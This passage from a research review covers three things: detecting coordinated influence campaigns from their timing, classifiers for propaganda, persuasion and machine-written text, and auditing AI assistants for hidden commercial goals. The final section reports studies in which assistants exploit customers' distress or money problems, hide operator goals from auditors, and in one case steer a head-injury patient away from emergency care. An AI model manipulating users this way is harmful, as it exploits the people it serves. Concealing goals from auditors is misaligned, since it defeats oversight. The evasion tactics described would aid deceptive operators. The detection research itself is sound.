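Individual cases also varied widely around the average of 0.73, from −0.10 to 7.38. The average μ was 1.61 for reposting the same post and 0.44 for replying to the same post. It was only 0.06 for replying to the same account, so an operation whose members reply to the same people, but under different posts, leaves almost no trace in its timing.

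The predictions also depend heavily on the null model. The share of easy cases was 84% under the uniform-modality model, 81% under uniform-account, 54% under account-activity and 36% under item-virality, and all four agreed in only 22% of the cases that involved a single kind of action. Some of this variation arises because the datasets include only a sample of ordinary accounts, which leaves many posts with just two recorded reposts. For those posts, the item-virality model has only two times to draw from and can never produce a longer gap than the real one, so even a perfectly synchronised pair doesn't appear suspicious.

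An analyst can't look up a new campaign's row in the table, because estimating μ requires knowing who the campaign's members are. The formulas are more useful for planning a search. A platform can use them to estimate what size and strength of campaign it could find, and how strongly an empty result suggests that no such campaign exists.

### Dense groups turn up almost everywhere

In 190 of the 199 cases, a search of the table found a group of accounts with higher synchronisation scores than chance would produce, often in cases where the method recovered none of the operation. In the pooled cases, only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the typical group, depending on the null model, belonged to the operation Twitter had removed. These groups had average scores 1.5 to 3.8 times as high as the operation's own accounts.

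Some of them may be manipulators of another kind. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* gives the example of a spammer promoting a cryptocurrency with a hashtag that an operation also used. The spammer's accounts would count as innocent in the data. Other groups could be fan clubs, or news outlets that post on the hour. A tiny p-value for a dense group is good evidence that the accounts don't act independently, but not that anyone is hiding who they are.

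Researchers have drawn larger conclusions from such patterns. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported strategic interaction among operations from thirteen states. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) later undercut this kind of claim.

The dense groups also contradict the model behind the thresholds, which assumes that a table contains at most one campaign and that every other pair acts independently. Even without rival groups, the pairs' scores wouldn't be fully independent. If Ana posts at the same moments as Ben, and Ben at the same moments as Cal, then Ana's timing must match Cal's. The model also assumes that every pair of campaign members is equally synchronised, but a real operation may consist of several teams on different shifts. With many innocent dense groups in the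 table, finding the campaign is probably harder than the formulas imply.

### Why combining kinds of action helps less than it should

An operation too quiet to detect from its hashtags alone might be detectable when its links and reposts are also counted. Suppose a campaign has the same μ in each of M kinds of action, and the scores are independent. Adding the M scores for each pair multiplies the signal by M but the noise by only √M, so every threshold falls by a factor of √M. With seven kinds of action, the fast tests' threshold for 50 accounts among 10,000 would fall from 2.0 to 0.77, close to the average signal in the real operations.

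The real gain was smaller. A typical pair of accounts had shared items in only 1.34 of the seven kinds of action, so there was little to pool. Members of an operation also did different jobs, with some reposting and others using hashtags, so the pooled score mixed strong evidence with weak. Pooling made more operations count as easy (18 of the 26 under the account-activity model), but all of them were already easy in at least one kind of action alone.

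Recovery got worse on the combined data, where a search that returned a group of the right size had an F1 of at best 0.29, compared with a median of 0.64 in the easy single-action cases under that model. The comparison is a little unfair, because on the combined data the search is scored on finding nearly the whole operation in a larger crowd.

Silva and colleagues got a similar result from their own method on nine of the operations. Their best version multiplied the p-values for reposts, hashtags and links and reached an average AUC of about 0.75. Using only the strongest of the three signals for each pair of accounts changed the AUC by at most 0.02 in any operation. The AUC was nearly perfect for a Venezuelan operation but 0.34 for an Iranian one, where the method tended to rank ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the operation's. These scores leave out accounts that shared too little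 to test, and in one Chinese operation only 124 of 699 accounts had shared enough.

### The campaigns that hid badly

The cruder null models detected the operations best, even though they count ordinary people's routines and reactions to popular posts as signs of coordination. In the easy cases, the median F1 was 0.66 with the uniform-account model, 0.56 with the account-activity model and 0.35 with the item-virality model. The operations' accounts must therefore be so much more synchronised than other accounts that the false signs hardly affect detection.

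A careful operator could easily avoid that by giving each fake account its own waking hours and having it react to popular posts at the same pace as real fans. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä conclude that the operations in the data weren't hiding by matching the timing of ordinary accounts, and suggest that this may be because of which operations Twitter caught. If so, the labels are biased towards clumsy campaigns.

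The other possible cause is the mismatch between the operations' full timelines and the short samples from ordinary accounts, which also favours the uniform-account model. The results so far can't separate the two causes. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* suggests choosing operation accounts and ordinary accounts that were active over similar periods, and such data would also help identify the cause. If the crude models lost their lead on it, the mismatch would be the cause. Otherwise, biased labels would be the more likely explanation.

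Biased labels wouldn't change the thresholds, which don't depend on any data, but they would make 0.73 too high an estimate for campaigns that nobody has caught. If a careful operator got μ down to 0.3, a campaign could grow to about 100 accounts among 10,000 before any test of its timing became reliable. That limit applies only to evidence from timing, so a platform could still detect the campaign in other ways, such as by seeing all 100 accounts log in from the same phone.

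## Classifying text as propaganda, persuasion or machine-written

Even when a campaign hides its timing, software can analyze the text it publishes. Researchers have built classifiers for three properties of text. Propaganda classifiers look for rhetorical techniques on a fixed list, persuasion classifiers look for language meant to influence the reader, and detectors of machine-written text estimate whether a language model wrote a given text. These properties are easy to confuse because a covert campaign's posts may have all three, but each can occur without the others and without any campaign.

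### Propaganda techniques

Suppose a post reads: "Either we close the border or we lose our country, and only a traitor would vote against that." An annotator would probably mark name-calling and a false dilemma, which presents two options as the only ones. Other common techniques are loaded language (emotionally charged words), flag-waving (appeals to national or group identity) and causal oversimplification (blaming one cause for a problem that has several). *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 23 techniques and tests classifiers on three increasingly difficult questions: whether a text contains any technique, which ones it contains, and which exact words express them.

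Human annotators often disagree about how to label propaganda. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025) asked three annotators to choose the single most important propaganda technique in each of a set of tweets about the war in Ukraine. An earlier project had labelled all the tweets as propaganda. All three annotators chose the same technique for only 7.6% of the tweets, and at least two did for 47.6%. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.12.

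The researchers then ran a second round in which a language model highlighted suspicious passages and suggested a technique for each. Full agreement rose to 47.9%, alpha rose to 0.59, and the average time per tweet fell from 152 seconds to 41. Some of this may reflect practice, and the second round used a different sample of tweets and one new annotator. The three annotators may also have followed the model, which would raise their agreement even where its suggestions were wrong. Their majority choice agreed closely with the model's overall label for the tweet, which they hadn't seen (0.84 on a similar scale).

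Agreement is better when annotators have more training and longer texts, but it is still far from complete. In the ProBel data, individual annotators' markings matched the final labels at about 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and experts had based those labels on the same markings. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.63 between annotators of Indian news, though from only 46 passages, which were chosen to include ambiguous cases.

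This uncertainty carries over to classifiers. The table gives F1 scores on ProBel's test sets, which contain news sentences and, for Arabic, social media posts as well. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are no longer the newest models from OpenAI and Google, were given only instructions. The table shows the better of two prompts for each. The trained model is much smaller and learned from about 38,500 labelled examples.

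| Language and question | Simple guessing | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English: any technique? | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| English: which techniques? | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| English: which words? | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Arabic: any technique? | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Arabic: which techniques? | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Arabic: which words? | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

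"Simple guessing" means tossing a coin for the first question, always naming the most common technique for the second, and marking the whole text for the third. In Arabic, always answering "loaded language" beat both large models on the second question. Training helps a lot there, but the gains carry over unevenly between languages. A version trained only on Arabic matched the model in the table, which was trained on both languages, at naming techniques in English. A version trained only on English scored 0.40 on the Arabic yes/no question, down from 0.44 before training.

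The trained model also recognises fewer techniques than its average scores suggest. It scored 0.80 for loaded language in Arabic and 0.44 in English, but nearly zero for causal oversimplification in both. It scored zero on 10 of the 11 techniques with fewer than 20 examples in the English test set. This is partly because examples are scarce and partly because some techniques can't be identified from a single sentence. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) found in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* that annotators had particular trouble with straw men, red herrings and whataboutism. To recognise a straw man, a reader has to remember what the opponent actually argued, perhaps several paragraphs earlier.

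Afroz and colleagues tried to raise scores by having a language model explain its reasoning before marking any words. Their software kept only the explanations that led to a better score and reused them as examples. On Indian news, the model scored 0.36 with this method, 0.26 with plain instructions and 0.41 after ordinary training on labelled articles. They score overlap differently from Kmainasi and colleagues, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But in both studies, current methods find the right words and name the right technique well under half the time.

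A recent classifier, described in *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026), looks far better, with an F1 of 0.98 at deciding whether a whole news article is propaganda. This task is easier because an article contains much more evidence than a sentence and the answer is only yes or no. The training data may also have made it easier. Of the 485 propaganda articles, 350 came from one collection, while 346 of the 359 non-propaganda articles came from another, so a classifier could do well partly by telling the two collections apart. This classifier must have learned more than that, though, because it also agreed closely with three human experts on 200 articles written by a language model.

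### Persuasion, loud and subtle

Persuasion classifiers ask a broader question, and *Persuaficial*, a set of about 65,000 texts in six languages, tests how well they do when AI wrote the text. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, started with texts that people had written and annotators had labelled as persuasive. The English ones came from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Four language models then produced new versions of each text in four ways:

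- They paraphrased it while keeping the level of persuasion the same.
- They rewrote it to make the persuasion "more subtle and harder to detect".
- They rewrote it for a stronger persuasive effect.
- They wrote a new persuasive text from a neutral one-sentence summary of the original.

The same four models also served as detectors. They were zero-shot judges, which means that they classified the texts without training on labelled examples, and their instructions told them to answer "No" when unsure. Each test combined 500 persuasive texts with the same 500 non-persuasive ones, all by human authors. These are the F1 scores on English news:

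| Detector | Human text | Paraphrased | Subtle | Intensified | From a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Whether AI persuasion is harder to detect than human persuasion depends on whether the language model is asked to be subtle. Without that instruction, a model tends to overdo the persuasion, which makes its text easier to detect than human writing. Across all the English data, detectors scored on average 20% lower on subtle texts than on the human originals, and 5% higher on intensified texts. The pattern was the same in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian.

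F1 scores make the change look smaller than it is. Every test used the same 500 non-persuasive texts, so each detector had the same number of false positives throughout, and any difference between the columns comes from recall. GPT-4.1 Mini could not have scored 0.90 in the last column if it had wrongly flagged more than about 116 of those texts. Given that limit, it detected between 59% and 72% of the human texts but only about a quarter to a third of the subtle texts.

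A detector that flagged every text would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67, because half the texts in each test are persuasive. No detector beat that F1 on the subtle news texts. On the Reddit forum, the detectors did no better than flagging everything even on the human texts, with scores between 0.62 and 0.67. That isn't surprising on a forum where almost everybody is arguing for something.

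It's less clear how dangerous the subtle texts are. Two annotators checked a sample of 400 generated texts for persuasion techniques and found that nearly all contained some and followed the instructions, but Modzelewski and colleagues didn't test whether the texts changed readers' minds. The subtle texts use "might" more often than human texts do and stick to plain statements. The detectors may have missed them because the persuasion was well disguised or because there was less of it. The detectors date from late 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

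### Machine-written posts

Detectors of AI-written text come in two main types. Training-free detectors use general statistical differences between human and machine writing. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so another language model can often predict its text better than human writing. One detector instead uses a model to correct the grammar and measures how much the text changes, on the theory that people make more mistakes. Trained detectors learn from labelled examples of human and AI text.

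The choice of examples matters a great deal. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, tried to produce the kind of text a malicious operator would. They collected 73,521 real messages in 17 languages from 6,326 users of Reddit and Telegram. For each user, a language model read some older conversations and wrote a profile of the user's languages and the topics they liked or disliked. A second model received the profile and a discussion the user had joined, and wrote a reply in the user's place, about as long as the real one. In half the runs, it also received the user's contributions to the five most similar earlier discussions. The researchers also replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks, which can give AI text away, unless the user had a habit of typing them.

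They trained four detectors on the resulting pairs of real and imitated messages, and tested them on users who weren't in the training data. Three of the detectors were small language models, and the fourth relied on a fixed list of linguistic features. They also used Fox8-23, a set of real Twitter accounts that contains bots running on language models. Researchers had identified those bots because some of their posts gave them away. The table shows AUC, for which 0.5 is chance:

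| Detectors | Imitated users, single posts | Fox8-23, single posts | Fox8-23, whole accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three training-free detectors | 0.65–0.68 | 0.54–0.59 | 0.67–0.81 |
| Two detectors trained on other data | 0.60–0.70 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.74–0.86 |
| Feature-based detector trained on the imitations | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Three language models trained on the imitations | 0.96–0.97 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.94–0.99 |

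A drop like the one from 0.97 to 0.72 is common because a detector learns patterns specific to the models and prompts that produced its training data. The detectors trained on other data did worse, and one scored 0.999 on texts like its training data but 0.62 on Fox8-23. At an AUC of 0.72, a detector comparing a random post by a person with a random post by a bot ranks the person's as more suspicious 28% of the time.

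Short posts are hard to classify because each word carries only a little evidence. "Totally agree, it's a disgrace" could come from anyone. On the imitated users, the best detector's AUC was 0.92 for posts of under 50 characters and 0.99 for posts of more than 150. Binoculars, a training-free detector, scored 0.62 and 0.78.

Pooling an account's posts gets round this. Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all the posts by each account, and their best detector's AUC on Fox8-23 rose from 0.72 to 0.99. With just 20 posts per account it was already about 0.97. A simple model explains most of the gain. Suppose the scores of human posts and of AI posts follow two bell curves of the same width, with averages d standard deviations apart. Averaging n independent posts narrows both curves by a factor of √n, and the AUC becomes

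AUC = Φ(d √n / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An AUC of 0.72 for single posts corresponds to a d of about 0.82. The formula then predicts 0.90 for 5 posts and 0.995 for 20.

The actual result for 20 posts is somewhat lower than predicted, which suggests that an author's posts aren't independent. Some people probably write in a style that the detector consistently misclassifies as AI, and averaging more of their posts won't correct the error. Averaging also helps less if a bot's operator writes some of the posts by hand, and it helps little with a throwaway account that posts only twice.

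Fox8-23 is also an easy test by now. Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that it predates today's more capable models and contains only bots exposed by their operators' carelessness. In their own data, detection gets harder as the imitating model gets larger or sees more about the user. The best detector's AUC was 0.98 on text from the smaller of the two models and 0.96 on text from the larger. It fell from 0.99 when the imitating model saw only the profile and the current discussion to 0.95 when it also saw the user's earlier conversations. In Chinese, the AUC was only 0.73. Both were 2025 models that anyone can download, and the researchers didn't train them to imitate anyone, which a determined operator could do.

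### Watermarks and provenance labels

A watermark avoids guesswork about style, because the company that runs the language model plants a signal in the text on purpose. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a well-known method in 2023. Before the model picks each word, a secret key and the preceding word determine a random split of the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The software then nudges the model towards green words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words in a text. (Models really work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.)

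A person who doesn't know the key will use green words about half the time. If a text has T words and G of them are green, the evidence for a watermark is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give. Suppose the nudge makes 75% of the words green. A 200-word text then has 150 green words and a z of 7.1, which would practically never happen by chance. A 20-word post has 15 green words and a z of 2.2. About 1 in 50 human posts of that length would have at least as many, so a platform that relied on this test would accuse a lot of innocent people. As with detectors based on style, pooling an account's posts would help.

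Rewriting weakens the signal. If an operator has a second model without a watermark paraphrase the text, the new wording brings the green share back towards half. Changing single words by hand also weakens the signal somewhat, because each word determines the split for the next one. A larger problem is that some text comes from models that never had a watermark. An operator who runs an open model on a private computer controls the software that picks the words and can leave the nudge out. A strong watermark is therefore good evidence that a particular company's model wrote the text, but the lack of one shows almost nothing about whether a person or a model wrote it.

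Provenance labels record a file's origin instead of hiding a signal in its wording. Under C2PA, an industry standard, a program that creates or edits a file can attach a signed record of what it did, and the signature reveals later tampering. These labels suit photographs and videos better than comments, because copying a paragraph into a post usually leaves the record behind, and a screenshot or retyped version loses it too. An operator can also use a tool that attaches no label. Honest users have less reason to remove a label or watermark, so a platform that acted on these signals would mostly catch people who weren't hiding anything.

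### Honest text with the same properties

Even a perfect classifier of any of these three kinds wouldn't be a manipulation detector. Piskorski and colleagues had annotators mark persuasion techniques in Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates, where members speak in public and under their own names. At least one technique appeared in 50% of the Bulgarian sentences and 46% of the Polish ones, compared with 59% in Russian Telegram posts, mostly about the war in Ukraine. The researchers chose controversial topics, so routine debates may contain fewer. Still, software that identified every technique correctly would flag about half of these politicians' sentences.

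In *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026) found that untrained classifiers tended to flag tweets that combined words about the war in Ukraine with words like "Nazi", even when the tweets were reporting news or criticising the rhetoric. Training sharply reduced these errors. But people who argue against propaganda usually have to quote it, so their writing shares some of its vocabulary.

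Stähelin and colleagues also tried labelling what a tweet was meant to achieve, such as shifting blame or confusing the audience. These labels come closer to capturing manipulation than technique labels do. Annotator agreement on them was only 0.31, compared with 0.59 for technique labels. This comparison may make intent labels look worse than they are, because 0.59 is also the agreement Sahitaj and colleagues reached when annotators had a language model's suggestions. Without suggestions, agreement on techniques was 0.12.

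A classifier also can't reliably infer an author's intent from the text. Jose and colleagues asked three language models for articles on the same topics, some as propaganda and some not. Their classifier flagged none of GPT-4o's non-propaganda articles as propaganda, but 14% of Llama 3.1's and 24.5% of Mistral Small 3's. Human experts mostly agreed with its classifications of Llama's articles, so some of the flagged articles did read like propaganda even though the researchers hadn't asked for it.

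Machine-written text is an even poorer sign of manipulation. People use chatbots to translate their posts or fix their grammar, and somebody who does this every day will have a consistently high score. Averaging the scores of 20 of that person's posts gives stronger evidence that AI wrote them, which may be true, but it doesn't show that the person is manipulating anyone. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that their detectors should not be used to ban accounts automatically, and that a person should review each case before any punishment. A detector that worked correctly would also not have flagged any human-written articles that the Russian campaign copied for its supposed institute in Israel.

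Lie detection has the same limitation. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 3,653 models that classify statements as true or deceptive, with an average accuracy of 74.4%. Even a perfect classifier might have found nothing wrong with the comments about electricity prices. ProBel's list of 23 techniques also omits making a lot of factual claims, which seemed to give AI its advantage in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

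Requiring a post to trigger all three classifiers wouldn't solve the problem either. A volunteer might ask a chatbot for a rousing appeal for a food bank and post it under their own name. That post could trigger all three, since it could be machine-written, persuasive and full of loaded language. A paid operator who types calm, reasonable comments from a dozen false accounts might trigger none. A monitor would need data on logins, prompts or links between accounts to tell the two apart.

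## Detecting manipulation in conversations with AI assistants

Coordination detectors need data from many accounts that push the same message, which a monitor rarely has for a private conversation with an AI assistant. The chat has one customer and one assistant, and neither has to pretend to be somebody else. A company that wants its assistant to steer customers towards a product can say so in the system prompt, which the company writes and the assistant receives before the conversation starts. The customer never sees this prompt, and anybody checking from outside sees only the conversation itself.

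In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much those words reveal. In one scenario, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight can take either a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund. With no sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the system prompt told it to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to accept $270 less, replying, "Considering how tight things are right now, I'd strongly suggest" taking the voucher.

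### A test with known goals

The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions of this kind, 45 in each of 12 areas such as health, insurance and travel. They put each decision to 15 language models, 20 times per model, without giving the model a goal. If a model clearly preferred one option, they made the other the operator's goal. Models had a clear preference in about 96% of the combinations of model and decision. An assistant that pushes the goal is therefore usually departing from the advice it would otherwise give.

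Each customer message disclosed one of four vulnerabilities: distress, shortage of money, lack of knowledge, or having nobody to ask. A matched control message differed by one sentence, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." The controls matter because an assistant with a sales goal may use whatever a customer tells it. For example, if the goal raised the share of exploitative replies from 2% to 20% for customers short of money and from 1% to 9% for customers who were not, the targeting effect would be the difference between the two increases, 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points.

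A reply counts as exploitative if it uses the situation a user has disclosed as a reason to take the operator's option, decide now or stop asking others. Expressing sympathy or explaining the costs doesn't count. Jiang and colleagues collected 619,600 replies and had two language models label each one. The models agreed fairly well on whether a reply pushed the goal (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85) but less well on whether it was exploitative (0.60). Two people who labelled 300 replies by hand also agreed less on whether a reply was exploitative. When both people chose the same label and both models did too, the people's label matched the models' 96% of the time.

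The system prompts came in five versions. One had no goal, and one stated the goal plainly. The other three also told the assistant to conceal the goal, described it as company policy, or promised 100 points for each success and asked the assistant to consider what the customer wanted and feared. The table shows how often replies pushed the goal option:

| System prompt | Nine open models | Gemini-3.6-Flash | GPT-6.1-sol |
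|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 13.9% | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| Goal, with orders to conceal it | 26.2% | 49.4% | 1.4% |
| Goal, stated plainly | 54.1% | 88.0% | 2.1% |
| Goal, as company policy | 62.5% | 89.0% | 1.6% |
| Goal, with points for success | 69.3% | 82.9% | 1.8% |

Fourteen of the 15 models followed the goal, and 12 used distress or money worries to support it. Among the nine open models, which anyone can download, a plainly stated goal produced a targeting effect of 10.4 points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for distressed customers. It produced no such effect for people with nobody to ask, and the models exploited a lack of knowledge slightly less often than they exploited knowledge. When these models were told to conceal the goal, the effect for distress disappeared, but the effect for money was almost unchanged at 10.2 points.

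Some of the replies could do serious harm. Gemini-3.6-Flash had the goal of keeping an anxious customer with a head injury out of the emergency room, and advised the customer to rest in a dark room and "sleep it off at home" because they felt so overwhelmed. Other models resisted their goals. For example, GPT-5.4-mini advised a customer who was short of money against paying for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. Developers can evidently build models that don't target customers' distress or money worries, though the newest Gemini model in the test did so more than the open models did.

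### Exploitation and ordinary salesmanship

An auditor who reads such conversations might be a platform that hosts many companies' assistants, a browser extension, or a consumer agency with a pile of complaints. Jiang and colleagues divided the auditor's work into three tasks and trained separate detectors for each:

| Task | What the detector must tell apart | AUC, counting words and word pairs | AUC, fine-tuned language models |
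|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Exploitative pushes from all other replies | 0.83–0.86 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Exploitation | Exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk | 0.67–0.70 | 0.85–0.92 |
| Attribution | Pushes made under an operator's goal from pushes made without one | 0.84–0.87 | 0.86–0.90 |

The detectors learned only from replies by open models with a plainly stated goal, because an auditor can produce such replies independently. The tests used new decisions and all four kinds of goal prompt, and included six closed models from OpenAI and Google. Each set contained equal numbers of positive and negative replies for every combination of decision, model and customer message, so a detector couldn't succeed by assuming that customers with money worries are always exploited. A detector that read only the customer's message was right exactly half the time.

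Screening is the easiest task because many of the other replies don't push anything. Separating exploitation from sales talk is harder, since both recommend the same option, often in similar words. The best detector that read only the reply got 79% right, and 83% when it was also given the customer's message. Zero-shot judges did much worse. Three small ones scored 52% to 53%, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash averaged about 62%.

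Differences in ability probably don't explain the whole gap. The labels came from two language models that scored each reply sentence by sentence, and a trained detector can learn those models' labelling patterns, while the zero-shot judges had to judge each reply as a whole. The test sets also left out replies on which the two labelling models disagreed, which are presumably the hard ones. Because half the replies in each set are positive, the accuracy figures don't show how precise a detector would be when exploitation is rare.

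The customer's message helps detectors because the same sentence can be harmless or exploitative depending on what the customer has said. To test this, the researchers replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite in thousands of exchanges, keeping the replies the same, and had the judges label the new pairs. On pairs where the label changed, a detector that read only the reply could do no better than chance, while one trained on both the message and the reply got 96% right. The detectors don't rely only on stock phrases, since paraphrasing the replies and banning phrases like "given your" and "you mentioned" lowered the AUC by just 0.03.

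Two weaknesses seem more serious to me than the average scores suggest, one of them being where the misses fall.

The best detector was less reliable for customers short of money, who most need protection. It missed 29% of the exploitative pushes that open models aimed at these customers, compared with 10% for matched customers who had plenty. For closed models, it missed 30% and 3%, respectively. Kind replies also mention a customer's money problems, so "I know money is tight" can introduce either honest advice or a sales pitch.

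Detectors also do worse on vulnerabilities missing from their training data. When Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on three of the four vulnerabilities and tested them on the fourth, the AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.84 for detectors trained on the same amount of data covering all four. Leaving out a whole family of models lowered the AUC by only 0.01. This is probably because assistants used a different tactic for each vulnerability. They mostly offered distressed customers relief, told those short of money that the cost was really a saving or an investment, and offered lonely ones somebody to rely on. An auditor can collect replies from every major model in a week, but no training set will cover every vulnerability that customers mention, which will also include bereavements, addictions and visa problems.

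### Who ordered the push

Finding an exploitative push doesn't show that the operator intended it. The open models pushed the less favoured option in 13.9% of replies even when they were given no goal, and Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on user feedback learned to target the people most open to manipulation. Before blaming the airline, an auditor has to rule out that the model pushed the voucher without being told to.

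Attribution worked well when the prompt stated the goal plainly, with an AUC of about 0.95 on the open models. When the prompt also told the assistant to conceal the goal and write like a neutral adviser, the AUC fell to 0.61 on the open models and 0.53, close to chance, on the closed ones. Two human annotators did little better, correctly attributing 56% and 66% of 50 such replies. Detectors of exploitation still scored about 0.90 when the goal was concealed. An auditor could therefore have good evidence that an assistant had exploited a customer but almost none about who initiated the exploitation.

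The results depend heavily on how the assistant conceals its goal. Attribution reached 0.88 when the assistant wrote like a caring friend but 0.48 when it stuck to plain facts, which suggests that the detectors had mainly learned to recognise a salesperson's tone. Training on a mix of all four goal prompts raised the AUC for concealed goals on the closed models from 0.53 to 0.84, and lowered it by less than 0.02 on the other prompts. But the mix has to include some form of concealment. Detectors trained on the plain, caring-friend and plain-facts styles reached 0.82 on the neutral-adviser style, which they hadn't seen, while those trained without any concealed goals reached only about 0.60. An auditor should therefore write many different concealment prompts, and expect operators to think of others.

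These detectors judge one reply at a time, and an auditor with access to many conversations could do better by counting how often an assistant pushes the same option. Gemini-3.6-Flash pushed the goal option in 7.9% of replies when it had no goal and in 49.4% when it had a concealed one. In 20 comparable conversations, that is about 2 pushes versus 10, a difference chance would hardly ever produce. The open models' rates are closer, at 13.9% and 26.2%, so a difference of 3.5 standard deviations would take about 100 conversations. The auditor would need to know which model the company uses and how it behaves without a goal. Counting also works best for a hosting platform, which may see thousands of chats with the same assistant.

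### Registering commercial goals

Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could get around the attribution problem by requiring operators to register their commercial goals. An auditor who found an assistant pushing a voucher exploitatively could then check whether the airline had registered "promote vouchers" as a goal. The detector would only have to find the exploitation, which it can do even when the assistant conceals its goal.

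An operator who orders the assistant to conceal a goal is unlikely to register it, but a platform that hosts the assistant could check the register against the system prompt it already stores. An unregistered goal would itself break the rules, so nobody would have to prove manipulation. The check fails for companies that run a model on their own servers, and for goals that a developer has trained into the model, since those needn't appear in any prompt. Vague entries such as "improve customer retention" would also be of little use. Registration would mostly make honest operators easier to hold to account and give platforms a reason to read prompts.

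Who gets the information matters, because telling customers may achieve little. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books first, 22% of people chose one, compared with 61% when a chatbot was instructed to promote them. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label to the chatbot lowered this only to 56%, a difference small enough to be chance. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, 41% still chose a sponsored book, and only 15% of people reported noticing any bias. More specific warnings may work better. In the experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, explaining the assistant's tactics and hidden incentives during the chat reduced belief change by 78%.

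Salvi and colleagues call for independent audits of system prompts, and their data suggest why transcripts may not be enough. The chatbots hedged their descriptions of non-sponsored books with caveats or kept them short and flat, and this treatment predicted people's choices better than the praise for sponsored books did. A detector of manipulative sentences would have nothing to flag in a dull description of a rival book, so an auditor would have to compare how the assistant treats different products, preferably over many conversations.

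### Manipulative wording and manipulative effect

Jiang and colleagues measured what assistants wrote, not whether customers followed the advice. Their test used single replies in English to invented customers with two options, whereas real conversations are longer and messier. Studies that measured people's beliefs and choices have found only a weak connection between how manipulative a conversation looks and how much it changes those beliefs and choices.

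The largest of them, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed a policy, an investment or a health supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while others read cards that argued for one side. One version of the model had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another had the same goal but was told not to deceive. In the policy conversations, the first version used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. Both changed more minds than the cards did, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. Explicit instructions to manipulate did help on some measures in the finance and health conversations, so the tactics can matter, but how often the model used them didn't reliably predict how well it persuaded people.

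People who saw appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while people who saw attacks on other groups were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt when people were already resisting. Still, a detector that scores guilt trips highly could flag conversations in which persuasion failed.

An assistant with a hidden goal can also influence people's decisions without any recognised tactics. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal conflicts. In the personal conflicts, 12.8% of decisions shifted to a harmful option after advice from a neutral assistant, compared with 42.3% for an assistant with a hidden goal and 41.5% for one that also had a list of psychological strategies. About 86% of people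 found the assistant with only the hidden goal helpful, nearly the same share as for the neutral one.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) compared detectors' scores with measured changes in belief. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice and rate a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. In some cases, the advice had a hidden incentive behind it. The researchers then ran prompts from existing detection methods on the conversations. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change. The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. Shen and colleagues point out that the detectors may still be good at finding manipulative language, which is their purpose.

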